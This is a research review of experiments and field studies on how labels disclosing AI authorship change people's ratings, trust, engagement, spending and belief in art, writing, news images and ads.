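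Unfavourable information given before tasting doesn't always lower ratings. Almenberg and Dreber (2011), in *When Does the Price Affect the Taste?*, varied both the price of a wine and when tasters learned it. Disclosing a high price before tasting raised ratings considerably, though only among women, and disclosing a low price did not lower ratings. They conclude that a host can safely tell guests what the wine cost. A low price may put tasters off less than vinegar or a bad review, since plenty of people are pleased to find a good cheap wine. By analogy, an early AI label should lower ratings most among people who take it as a warning about the work.

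### Why late news can still lower ratings of pictures

Chen and colleagues report that in an experiment by Popescu and colleagues, people rated an image blind, then rated it lower after learning that AI had made it. Chen and colleagues mention no group that rated the images twice without learning about the maker, so boredom could explain some of the drop.

*Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift in AI-Generated Visual Information Systems* (Jia, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which 92 people rated four AI-generated images on a five-point scale, first without labels and then with them. In the second round, two images were labelled human and two were labelled AI. Ratings rose for the images labelled human and fell for those labelled AI.

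This experiment had no such group either, but boredom alone should lower all the ratings, so it can't easily explain why some rose. The bigger problem is that every participant saw the same label on each image. There were only two images per label, so the result could partly reflect which pictures improve on a second viewing and which become tiresome. Jia and colleagues therefore don't attribute the result to the label alone. Swapping the labels for half the participants would have solved the problem.

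These participants had already recorded a rating, so a wish to be consistent should have made them more reluctant to change their judgement than the pub customers, who hadn't voiced their opinions. Their ratings changed anyway, although some people may have guessed what the researchers expected.

One good reason late information might affect pictures more than drinks is that people can look at a picture again. Pub customers who learned about the vinegar after drinking the beer had only a memory of the taste, whereas Jia and colleagues showed each image again with its label, so the label could change what participants noticed the second time. This difference in procedure may explain the apparent conflict with the beer results. An experiment closer to the pub study would take the picture away, reveal the maker and ask for a rating from memory.

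The other reason is that the maker may be part of what people are judging. People can tell whether vinegar spoils a beer by tasting it, but they may not be able to tell how a picture was made by looking at it. A label shown afterwards should therefore lower their opinion of the achievement, even if it doesn't change their pleasure, as with Dutton's sped-up Liszt recording.

Information about a picture can also affect the immediate response to it. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eiserbeck and colleagues presented real photographs of faces as either authentic or AI-generated. When people believed a smiling face was AI-generated, the usual emotional response largely disappeared from their early brain activity. Their response to angry faces did not change. Mitrevska and colleagues found that their own labels had no detectable effect on a later brain signal associated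 with emotional engagement. They suggest the results differ because a smile already conveys emotion that a label can undermine. If so, an AI label might weaken the response to a touching scene more than to a landscape.

Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues in which 65 people rated 60 images for attractiveness and judged whether a computer had made each one. Some judged the source first and others rated attractiveness first. In both groups, people gave lower ratings to images they thought were computer-generated. This is only weak evidence about the effect of learning the source after seeing an image, because people who rated first may already have suspected a computer while they were looking.

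### "Generated", "assisted" or "edited"

Readers seem to object more to a text that AI drafted than to one that AI polished. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), online workers wrote 407 short essays and stories. Some wrote alone, some used ChatGPT only to edit their drafts, and others revised a first draft that ChatGPT wrote. Another 786 people rated six pieces each, from one to five stars. About half of them first learned whether and how the writer had used AI, and the rest were not told.

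Telling raters that ChatGPT had produced the draft lowered the ratings of both essays and stories (p < 0.001). Telling them that it had only edited the text lowered the ratings of stories (p = 0.011) but did not clearly lower those of essays. Ratings of AI-drafted essays fell by 0.32 stars among raters who were confident in their own writing and by 0.23 among the others. Raters also disagreed more about the same AI-drafted essay once they knew about the AI, so some reacted much more strongly than the average drop suggests.

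Li and colleagues compared a true notice with no notice, which makes these results unusually relevant to disclosure rules. They also found that telling raters a person had written a text without AI made no significant difference. A human label therefore seems to add little, at least for short texts by unknown writers, so Raj and colleagues' 6% penalty is less likely to have come mainly from the human label raising ratings.

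The experiment is less conclusive about wording. Every notice was true, so "generated" and "edited" appeared on different texts, and any notice may have affected the ratings of those texts differently. Among raters who were confident writers, disclosure lowered ratings by 0.26 stars for AI-drafted stories and 0.18 for AI-edited ones, a difference well within sampling error. Raters who knew ChatGPT well marked down AI-edited stories, while mainly those who knew it less well marked down AI-drafted ones. Some of these smaller-group results are hard to interpret, because splitting the raters by confidence and familiarity gives 24 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance alone.

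Li and colleagues suggest that raters either give less credit to a writer who let ChatGPT do the drafting or expect more from a text written with that much help. Under either explanation, "edited with AI" should carry a smaller penalty than "AI-generated". But "AI-assisted" probably still lowers ratings, since Raj and colleagues' readers also marked down work done jointly by a person and AI.

A fuller description can increase respect for the artist without making the picture more appealing. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* reports two studies with 774 people in Britain, who saw identical paintings described as made by hand, with an ordinary image generator, or with a generator personalised to the artist. People gave the artist more credit for the achievement when the generator was described as personalised rather than ordinary, but they did not like the paintings more or call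 them "true art" more readily. Artists who want credit therefore have a good reason to explain how they used AI.

The reason given for using AI can matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images. People responded better when a news organisation explained that it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited cost or added only a simple disclaimer. Even with the privacy explanation, they trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. The EU's basic "AI" icon leaves room for such an explanation, but people who see only "AI GENERATED" can imagine the least flattering reason.

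Some label wordings also imply that the publisher is dishonest. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises research in which people correctly associated "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The EU's icon for altered content uses "MODIFIED", which is probably a better choice. A publisher who took "manipulated" from the legal definition of a deepfake might lose trust, even though the label wasn't meant to imply dishonesty.

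Researchers distinguish labels that describe a process, such as "made with AI", from labels that warn of harm, such as "this image may mislead you". According to Jia and colleagues, Wittenberg and colleagues found that a label's effects depended partly on whether it described a process or warned of harm. The European labels describe a process, but pictures need one only when someone might wrongly take the content for real. Viewers could therefore read the same icon as a neutral note about how the picture was made or as a warning. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies that document confusion about what AI labels mean.

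### Do people notice the label?

A label can't change the opinion of someone who never registers it, so for an audience as a whole:

average effect = share who register the label × effect on those who do

In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, about 86% of readers could recall the stated author of a story. If the effect on people who notice a label is d = −0.24, as for creative writing, the average effect across an audience like this would be −0.21. If only 30% noticed the label, it would be −0.07. A penalty measured among attentive participants is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of a small icon in a busy feed.

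Mitrevska and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people as they looked at 240 faces for four seconds each. Two thirds of the faces had a small white label in the bottom right corner, too far from the centre of the face to read without moving the eyes. The label did not change how quickly people first fixed their gaze on the image. People made about 4% more fixations (pauses of the gaze) on AI-generated faces with a label than on those without one, and those fixations were about 5% shorter. On real faces, the label hardly changed the number of fixations. Total viewing time did not clearly change.

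This suggests that a corner label can change how people explore a face. The researchers suggest that viewers may have glanced at the label and then gone back to check the face against it. The measurements can't confirm this because they covered the whole image, including the label, so some of the extra fixations may have been on the label itself. They also can't show how many people read it.

The brain recordings suggest that people may register a label within about a third of a second, but the estimates are too uncertain to rely on. After every face, participants also had to say whether they thought generative AI had made it, which gave them a reason to look for a label that people scrolling through holiday photos don't have. The experiment didn't measure how attractive or well made participants thought the images were, so it can't show whether the change in gaze affects ratings.

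In *Eyes can tell*, Zhou and Kawabata (2023) found that people looked longer at paintings they believed a human had made, although their ratings did not differ significantly. People may spend more time on human work because they expect more from it. They may also assume that a painting that has held their attention is human work, much as Chen and colleagues' respondents tended to attribute their favourite picture to a human.

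Research on label design suggests that people understand most designs once they see them. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Gamage and colleagues tested ten designs that varied in tone, colour, icon, position and amount of detail. All ten led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others. A clearer icon might therefore increase the penalty even if it adds no information, because more people would notice and believe it.

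### First exposure, captions and end credits

A label that appears before the work, such as a line above an article or a spoken disclaimer before a song, should have the largest effect. It reaches people before they have formed an opinion, as the early news about the vinegar did, so it can change both what they notice and what they say. But if people react to AI more as they do to a low price than to vinegar, Almenberg and Dreber's results suggest that even an early label may do little harm.

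A label in the corner of a picture appears at the same time as the work, but viewers may well look at the picture first. Even then, they read the label before they have done most of their viewing, so it should affect their judgement more like a label shown before the picture than one shown after it.

Some visitors to an exhibition read the caption before they look at the picture, while others look first or never read it. Jia and colleagues' results suggest that people who read it later may still lower their ratings, because they can look at the picture again. But the average effect should be smaller than for a notice that everyone sees first. A caption can also explain what the artist did, which could protect the credit people give the artist, though perhaps not the picture's appeal.

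A label in the end credits is most like telling the pub drinkers after they had tasted the beer, because most viewers will judge the film without watching it again. If viewers respond as the drinkers did, the label will barely change how much they say they enjoyed the film. Their opinions of the acting or visual effects could still fall, because those are judgements of somebody's achievement and viewers have just learned that a machine did part of the work. The label won't affect viewers who leave when the credits start. European publishers can't wait until the end credits to disclose AI use, because even the lighter rule for creative works requires disclosure by the first exposure.

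A late notice may also lower ratings more when people are judging whether something is true, because they can decide they believe an article less without reading it again. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt put their disclosure at the end of an article, and it still made readers think the article was less accurate.

None of these experiments compared viewers who saw a notice at the start of a film with viewers who saw the same notice at the end. Such an experiment would be simple to run, and it should include a third group who see no notice. Viewers should rate how much they enjoyed the film separately from how impressive they found the work behind it. If the drink results carry over to film, moving the notice to the end should protect enjoyment more than it protects admiration.

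## How do people judge unlabelled works once others are labelled?

People used to assume that a person had made an unlabelled picture. Before their main experiments, Horton and colleagues showed 105 people 28 images, half by respected painters and half by AI programs imitating them. The participants knew that some images came from AI and rated the origin of each from 1 (definitely human-made) to 6 (definitely AI-made). The average rating was 2.60 for the paintings and 2.65 for the AI images.

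That was several years before Midjourney and similar generators, and audiences have probably become more suspicious since. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic, and their opinion of the news outlet was about 10 percentage points lower. An unlabelled work can therefore face an AI penalty just because people suspect it is AI-made, although people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to call its photograph fake.

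### The picture people like best

In autumn 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers which of 50 unlabelled pictures humans had made. Twenty-four were human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to digital illustrations, and 26 came from image generators. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60% right. Respondents answered "human" for 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI ones.

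Participants then named their favourite picture. The 9,152 who had also judged whether their favourite was human-made said it was 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for everyone else who judged the same pictures.

Some people call nearly everything human, and some pictures look human to nearly everyone. The researchers therefore used fixed effects, which give each person and each picture a separate baseline:

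chance of answering "human" = person's baseline + picture's baseline + 22.1 points if it is the person's favourite

Suppose half of all respondents say a human made a certain picture, and Anna answers "human" 10 percentage points more often than the average respondent. These two baselines predict a 60% chance that she will say a human made this picture. If it is her favourite, the chance rises to about 82%.

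Recognising real paintings can't explain the gap, because it was about as large for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4). It was also just as large among people who had never seen any of the pictures before. Nor is the gap mainly due to people liking styles they assume are human-made, as someone who loves classical painting might. It was still 19 to 20 points when the researchers compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human.

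Choosing the pictures they liked did not help people find the human-made ones. AI had made 56% of the favourites and 52% of the other pictures.

People who disliked AI art were less likely to choose an AI-made favourite, but those who did were more likely to mistake it for human work. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% picked an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those people believed a human had made it. Among respondents with the highest opinion, the figures were 60% and 56%. The people who disliked AI art most were also the most accurate group overall, so lack of skill doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason is that they chose AI pictures that also looked human to other people.

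Knowing about human art didn't weaken the link between liking a picture and thinking it human. Self-described art experts got 67% of the pictures right, compared with 59% for people who knew almost nothing about art, but the experts still had a gap of 22.8 points for favourites. Knowing about AI art may weaken the link. The gap was 18.0 points among people who regularly generate or critique AI images and 7.4 points among those who called AI art their job or greatest passion, although that group had only 63 people.

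The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a difficult test, and Alexander had screened out AI pictures with obvious defects. Unlike most people scrolling through pictures, the respondents were also looking for AI work.

### Does liking cause the belief, or the reverse?

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, in which case their own guess would have the same effect as a label. If so, the gap should be larger among people who care more about human authorship, and it was 24.8 points among those most negative about AI art and 16.6 among those most positive. Respondents also named their favourite only after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen from the ones they had already decided were human.

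People may instead reason that if a picture moves them, a human must have made it. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. It would explain why even admirers of AI art showed a sizeable gap, and why readers in the poetry experiment were more likely to credit a human with poems they had already rated highly. But those readers may already have suspected that a human or a machine wrote a poem when they rated it.

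A third possibility is that one impression causes both answers. A viewer who senses a deliberate choice in a picture's composition may like the picture more and also be more inclined to think a person made it. The fixed effects can't remove this, because they adjust for how a picture strikes people in general, not for how it strikes one viewer. People may also want their answers to be consistent.

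To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much people enjoy a picture without changing the picture. For example, they could play pleasant music and remind only some viewers that it may be lifting their mood. If people treat their enjoyment as evidence that a person made the picture, the reminder should weaken the link between enjoying it and believing that a person made it. If the belief comes first and leads to the enjoyment, the reminder should make little difference.

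### What people infer from a missing label

Once some works are labelled, people treat the lack of a label as information about the others. The best-known evidence comes from a study of fact-checking, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), in which 5,271 Americans saw 12 true and 12 false news headlines. In one group, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by about 3.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It also raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning, whether true or false, by about 1.1 points, an increase called the implied truth effect.

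When some headlines carry warnings, even a careful reader should trust the others a little more than if there were no warnings at all, because a headline without a warning may have passed a check, though it may also be unchecked. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Putting a red "FALSE" stamp on most of the false headlines reduced willingness to share the stamped ones from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness to share the unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. When most of the true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp, the advantage of having no stamp disappeared and reversed slightly. This is good evidence for the explanation, because people could now tell that an unstamped headline had not been checked.

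### Tests with AI labels

The effect might not carry over from warnings that a headline is false to labels saying that AI made a picture. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each person saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and judged whether the event shown had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

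Either label lowered the perceived authenticity of an image by nearly 0.3 standard deviations. Images without a label gained 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This gain was smaller than the loss, but there were three times as many unlabelled images as labelled ones. If labels only moved belief from some images to others, a loss of 0.27 on each of three labelled images would balance a gain of 0.09 on each of nine unlabelled ones, and 0.09 is within the interval.

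The gain was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1) but not for unlabelled AI images alone (0.011). The difference between the two gains was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show whether unlabelled AI images benefit.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall change in people's tendency to attribute unlabelled AI images to humans. Its explanation is that two effects cancel out: seeing labelled images suggests that the others are authentic, but also reminds people that AI images exist and makes them more suspicious of everything. If so, partial labelling in a real feed could make unlabelled images seem either more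 or less authentic, depending on which effect is stronger.

Even when every AI-made image is labelled, the labels can affect how people judge unlabelled posts. In a survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 1,354 people judged 24 social media posts that combined true or false claims with real or AI-made images. People who saw AI labels were more likely than the unlabelled group to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have taken a missing label as a sign that the claim was true, although it showed only that AI had not made the picture. An experiment by Altay and Gilardi, cited in the same paper, found no such effect for AI labels on headlines, so it may be specific to images.

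All these experiments measured whether people believed what they saw. None measured whether an unlabelled picture seemed more beautiful or better made.

### Human work in mixed company

Suspicion can depend on what else people expect to see. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts, judging from their profiles. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, humans had written all the profiles, and the researchers presented the same ones as either human-written or AI-written. People trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought the set contained both kinds. In a mixed set, they also distrusted hosts whose profiles they suspected were AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect.

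A labelling law might create the conditions for this distrust by telling audiences that they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. But people sometimes mark AI work down even without a mixture. Raj and colleagues' readers each saw only one text and still rated it lower when it had an AI label. In one of Horton and colleagues' experiments, people who saw only AI-labelled pictures rated them as less skilful than did people who saw the same pictures without labels. People reading hosts' profiles may worry mainly about who is hiding something, and no host stands out if everyone uses AI, whereas people looking at art may want a human maker whatever other artists do.

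In the same experiment, the "mystery" group, who knew that some pictures were AI-made but not which ones, rated the whole set as less skilful than people who heard nothing about AI. Labels could therefore help human painters by limiting suspicion to the AI-made pictures.

Human work also seems to benefit from direct comparison with AI work. In three experiments by Horton and colleagues, with 1,903 participants, people rated a human-labelled painting higher after seeing an AI-labelled one than after seeing another human-labelled one. In the last experiment, which used a representative American sample and pictures from a larger set of 28, the gain in rated creativity was roughly d = 0.23, as calculated from the test statistic. Participants' attitudes to AI didn't explain the effect.

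The comparison also changed how much credit people gave the human for a painting made with AI. They thought the human had done 54% of the work when they had just seen an AI-labelled painting, but 37% when they had just seen a human-labelled one.

In all three experiments, the painting that gained was labelled as human-made. A painting with no label might gain less, because viewers would have to guess that a human made it.

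Placing works side by side may also reveal preferences that separate ratings miss. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* reports that 102 people who had to choose between two works preferred human art, in both liking and value, while ratings from 250 people did not reliably show this. Someone with a slight preference can rate both works a 5 but still choose the one they prefer. However, van Hees and colleagues also used forced choices, and their participants preferred the AI pictures. Whether people prefer human or AI art in a forced choice still depends on the works.

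### When labels are missing or wrong

Some AI work will stay unlabelled because publishers break the rules, and some because the law exempts it. How much a missing label should reassure viewers depends on how common these cases are. Let H be the share of works that humans made, c the share of AI works that carry a label, and m the share of human works that carry one by mistake. Then:

share of unlabelled works that are human-made = H(1 − m) / [H(1 − m) + (1 − H)(1 − c)]

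Suppose a hypothetical feed has 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-made. Publishers label 60% of the AI pictures and, by mistake, 2% of the human ones. That leaves 690 unlabelled pictures, of which 490, or 71%, are human-made. If publishers label 90% of the AI pictures instead, the human-made share rises to 91%.

Suppose that being sure a human made a picture adds 0.3 points to its rating, about the average penalty for AI labels on creative writing, and that partial confidence adds a proportional amount. Each unlabelled AI picture then gains 0.06 points, compared with a feed that has no labels, when publishers label 60% of AI pictures, and 0.12 points when they label 90%. Better compliance leaves fewer AI pictures unlabelled, 50 instead of 200, but gives each one more undeserved credit. The ten mislabelled human pictures lose about 0.14 points each.

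This calculation assumes that viewers know the rates and can't tell the pictures apart. In practice they can to some extent, so the credit will go mainly to AI pictures that look human. Human artists with a very smooth style may get less of it. When respondents in Alexander's test explained an answer by saying a picture looked too perfect or too clean, they had judged it human only 28% of the time.

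Researchers have measured some of these steps and only inferred others:

| Step | Measured or inferred? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled posts in general seem more authentic when others carry AI labels | Measured; small effect | Pawelczyk and colleagues; *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* |
| Unlabelled AI images seem more authentic too | Measured; no clear effect | Pawelczyk and colleagues; *It Works When It Works* |
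| People like unlabelled AI work more as a result | Inferred | Experiments in which a human label raised ratings |
| Human work with a false AI label gets lower ratings | Measured | Raj and colleagues' prize-winning stories |
| Unlabelled human work gains from AI-labelled work nearby | Inferred | Horton and colleagues' human-labelled paintings |

There is much stronger evidence that wrongly labelling human work as AI-made lowers its ratings than that AI work gains from being unlabelled. Viewers may have no way to notice the wrong label. Mitrevska and colleagues did record a stronger brain response, of a kind associated with re-evaluation, when a face carried the wrong label than when it carried none. But they had chosen faces whose origin most people could recognise, so a wrong label was easier to notice than it usually would be.

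Occasional errors do not seem to make people ignore labels. One group in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* saw a set of images in which a third were labelled wrongly, and still relied on the labels when judging posts with AI images. People are also not good at noticing such errors. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label and 49% said they had noticed real images with one, although the wording of the questions may have encouraged these answers. Creators do notice when their own work is mislabelled, and Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had flagged their real photographs.

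Labelling human work as well might remove the unearned credit, as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. YouTube already marks some videos as "Captured with a camera" when their metadata confirms it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label, which their experiment did not include. But once many painters have such a label, viewers may start to suspect those who don't, including painters who have never used AI and never thought to apply for one.

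## Do labels change what people buy, share, believe and make?

Most experiments on AI labels collect ratings, but someone can rate a picture lower and still share it or buy it. Websites record what people do, so several research teams have studied what happened after a site introduced AI labels. These labels aren't assigned at random, so each study has to separate the effect of the label from the effects of the kind of work and the kind of creator that get one.

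### Likes, shares and plays

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. The study analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary in the newsletter Science Says. Posts with a disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes and scored 7% lower on a combined measure of comments and shares.

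That is about 130 posts per account, enough to compare each creator's AI posts with their other posts. This comparison controls for differences between creators but not for differences between posts. For example, someone who uses AI mainly when they have little to show may get fewer likes on those posts with or without a label.

Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, which are better evidence that the label itself matters. They conclude that people engage less with labelled work because they feel a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that followers feel with a creator. Neither doubts about quality nor a general dislike of AI explained the drop. Participants thought the creators had put in 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The drop disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounds demanding to use, such as Photoshop's Neural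 Filters. People give likes partly to reward the creator, so someone who withholds one may still think the picture is just as good.

Studies disagree about whether AI labels make people less willing to like or share a post. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, who viewed Instagram profiles with different labels. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that people were less willing to like or share content labelled as AI-generated or AI-enhanced, especially emotional content. But Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites an experiment with 911 people that found no significant overall change. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels stating only that AI made something had little effect on people's intention to engage.

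These surveys are too small to detect an effect like the one on TikTok. Suppose 10% of viewers like a post and a label lowers the figure to 9.3%. If each participant chose whether to like one post, an experiment would need about 28,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Finding no effect among 911 people therefore doesn't rule out a 7% loss, which could matter to someone who earns a living from views.

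In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied a large video platform that introduced a disclosure policy. They compared categories that had a lot of AI content with those that had little, to rule out changes that affected the whole site. In their preliminary results, plays and likes of AI videos fell after the policy began. The comparison can't rule out the possibility that an influx of poor AI videos at the same time caused the drop.

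Among AI videos, those with a label received more engagement than those without one. The researchers suggest that open disclosure eases distrust. Creators who disclose may also be more careful, or their videos may have received more engagement because the platform showed them to more people. In February 2026, for example, the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu announced that it would restrict the distribution of AI posts whose creators had not labelled them (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*).

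Random assignment solves this problem. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* (Deng and Qian, 2026) is a registered trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with four groups that see different AI labels and one control group. It would test labels on a real platform in China, where they are compulsory.

### Pledges on Kickstarter

Likes cost nothing. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people pledge real money to projects that don't exist yet, and since 29 August 2023 creators have had to state on the project page whether and how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, analysed 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule began. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

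effect = (AI projects after − AI projects before) − (other projects after − other projects before)

Subtracting the change among other projects removes the effect of anything that affected all of Kickstarter, such as a weak economy. The researchers used the logarithm of the money pledged and adjusted for factors such as the project's category, its funding goal and the creator's previous successes. The estimated effect was −0.507, which means AI projects raised 39.8% less (e^(−0.507) − 1 = −0.398). The number of backers fell by 23.9%. Because of the logarithms, these percentages describe a typical project, not Kickstarter's total income.

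The "AI projects" are those whose title or description contained a term from a long list, from "machine learning" to "ChatGPT", and they made up 14.9% of the sample. If that share stayed the same after the rule began, about 3,060 of the later projects contained such a term, but only 1,185 of those had an AI disclosure. So roughly three in five of the projects that supposedly lost money because of disclosure may have disclosed nothing. If only the projects with a disclosure lost funding, theirs would have had to fall by about 73% to produce the average drop.

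Wang and Liang checked their result by matching the projects that disclosed AI use with earlier projects that were similar in other respects. In this analysis, funding fell by 63% and the number of backers by 47%. But the earlier projects may not have used AI, so the 63% could include backers' dislike of AI-made pictures that they would have recognised without a notice.

AI projects and other projects followed similar trends in the year before the rule, which includes ChatGPT's first nine months. This makes it less likely that the spread of AI alone caused the later gap. But AI tools kept getting better and cheaper, and if they attracted more careless creators after August 2023, the average AI project would have raised less money even without the rule. Disclosure probably reduced the money AI projects raised, but the evidence isn't good enough to put the reduction at 40%.

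A large effect is more plausible on Kickstarter than on TikTok because backers must trust a stranger to finish a project. If they think a creator who relied on AI is less capable, they have reason to worry about losing their money. Projects lost less when the disclosure was specific and personal, and more when AI had done most of the work or the creator sounded too enthusiastic about AI. In a related experiment, people who read a detailed disclosure rated their willingness to pledge 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for those who read a vague one. The pledges were hypothetical, and the final analysis included only 67 people.

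### Advertisements and cars

In field tests by Anindya Ghose and colleagues, summarised in NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, ads made entirely by AI attracted up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Telling people about the AI reduced clicks by 31.5%. According to HackerNoon's *Surprising Study Reveals the Right Way to Use Visual AI in Advertising*, this drop is relative to the human-made ads, so it reflects differences between the ads as well as the label.

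Suppose a human-made ad gets 100 clicks and an unlabelled AI ad gets 119. If the 31.5% drop is measured against the human-made ad, the labelled AI ad gets 68.5 clicks, 42% fewer than without the label. If the drop is measured against the unlabelled AI ad, the labelled ad gets about 82. Either way, the label more than cancels the AI ad's advantage, whereas the predicted lead of the ChatGPT poems shrank but did not disappear.

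A label can also make people act as if they trust a text more. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment with 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia between November 2024 and August 2025. A control group saw no summary of customer reviews. The other users saw a summary that was labelled "AI-Generated", labelled "Human Editor-Generated" or unlabelled, and that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths. The website assigned these versions at random, so the results can't be explained by labels appearing on a different kind of text.

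When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label raised the share of car viewings that led to a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.97%, but purchases fell from about 70 to about 38. The researchers think shoppers took both the praise and the criticism more seriously because they believed the AI had processed a large number of reviews. In their view, the praise encouraged shoppers to visit a dealer, but the criticism mattered more when they were deciding whether to spend around $62,000.

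The drop in purchases is hard to dismiss as chance, although it is based on about a hundred sales and is one of several comparisons. When the summary listed only strengths, purchases were nearly the same with the AI label (87) as without it (85). This fits the explanation that the label strengthens criticism, since these summaries contained none. The experiment didn't measure what shoppers thought of the writing. People may well believe that AI is good at summarising reviews and still prefer a story by a person.

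### Paying for a story

People may criticise AI writing and pay for it anyway. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans assess the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. One group knew this, while the other believed Brown had written it. Participants then made choices, with real consequences, about how much they would pay and how much typing work they would do to read the ending.

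The AI label lowered ratings of the story's authenticity, creativity and literary merit. It did not change how long people spent reading, what they would pay or how much work they would do. In *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Bowdoin College, 2025), the researchers write that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

With about 327 people in each group, the experiment had a more than 80% chance of detecting a payment difference of 0.24 standard deviations, the average rating penalty for creative writing. The human label also named an acclaimed author, which should have made a difference in payment more likely.

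But the ending of a half-read story is an unusual product, because a reader who wants to know what happens may pay for it whoever wrote it. The owner of a living-room picture, by contrast, will look at it for years and may have to tell guests where it came from. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) describes the largest of Millet and colleagues' experiments, in which 800 British participants were less willing to buy an art poster when the label credited AI. That purchase was hypothetical, so the poster and story experiments differ in both the product and whether the money was real. We can't tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

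Labels sometimes change what people pay more than how they rate a product. In the Colorado liquor stores, shoppers who had to honour their offers clearly lowered them after learning a wine's origin, but hardly changed their taste ratings. An equivalent test for AI art would involve selling the same print under different labels to people who keep it.

### Belief and persuasion

In Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's experiment with British adults, an AI label lowered an article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered readers' interest in universal basic income by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, but didn't significantly change their support for the policy (−0.022 on a five-point scale) or their concern about misinformation. Wang and colleagues sampled the public at random, so their estimates describe Britain in mid-2024 better than estimates from a panel of online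 volunteers could.

The result for policy support is fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about −0.11 to +0.06, which excludes a large loss of support. But this may not show that labels leave persuasion intact. Everyone read an article, so the experiment can't show whether the article changed anyone's mind, and if it didn't, there was no effect for the label to reduce.

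A better test measures how much a message changes people's opinions and whether a label reduces that change. The 2025 experiment *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* did this and found that labelled messages were just as persuasive. One explanation is that readers can judge an argument for themselves even if they don't trust its author. Facts are harder to check, so an unfamiliar source matters more for them. The result suggests that a government can label its AI-drafted leaflets without making them less persuasive, but also that labels may not protect voters from AI propaganda.

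Part of the loss in perceived accuracy seems to come from surprise. Wang and colleagues showed a random half of their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism before they read the article. The label then lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points in that half, compared with 0.24 in the other half. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. Only about half of the people asked said they had heard a great deal or quite a lot about generative AI, so the same label might have a weaker effect today.

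Reducing belief in a claim is useful only if the claim is false. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but also more sceptical of true ones.

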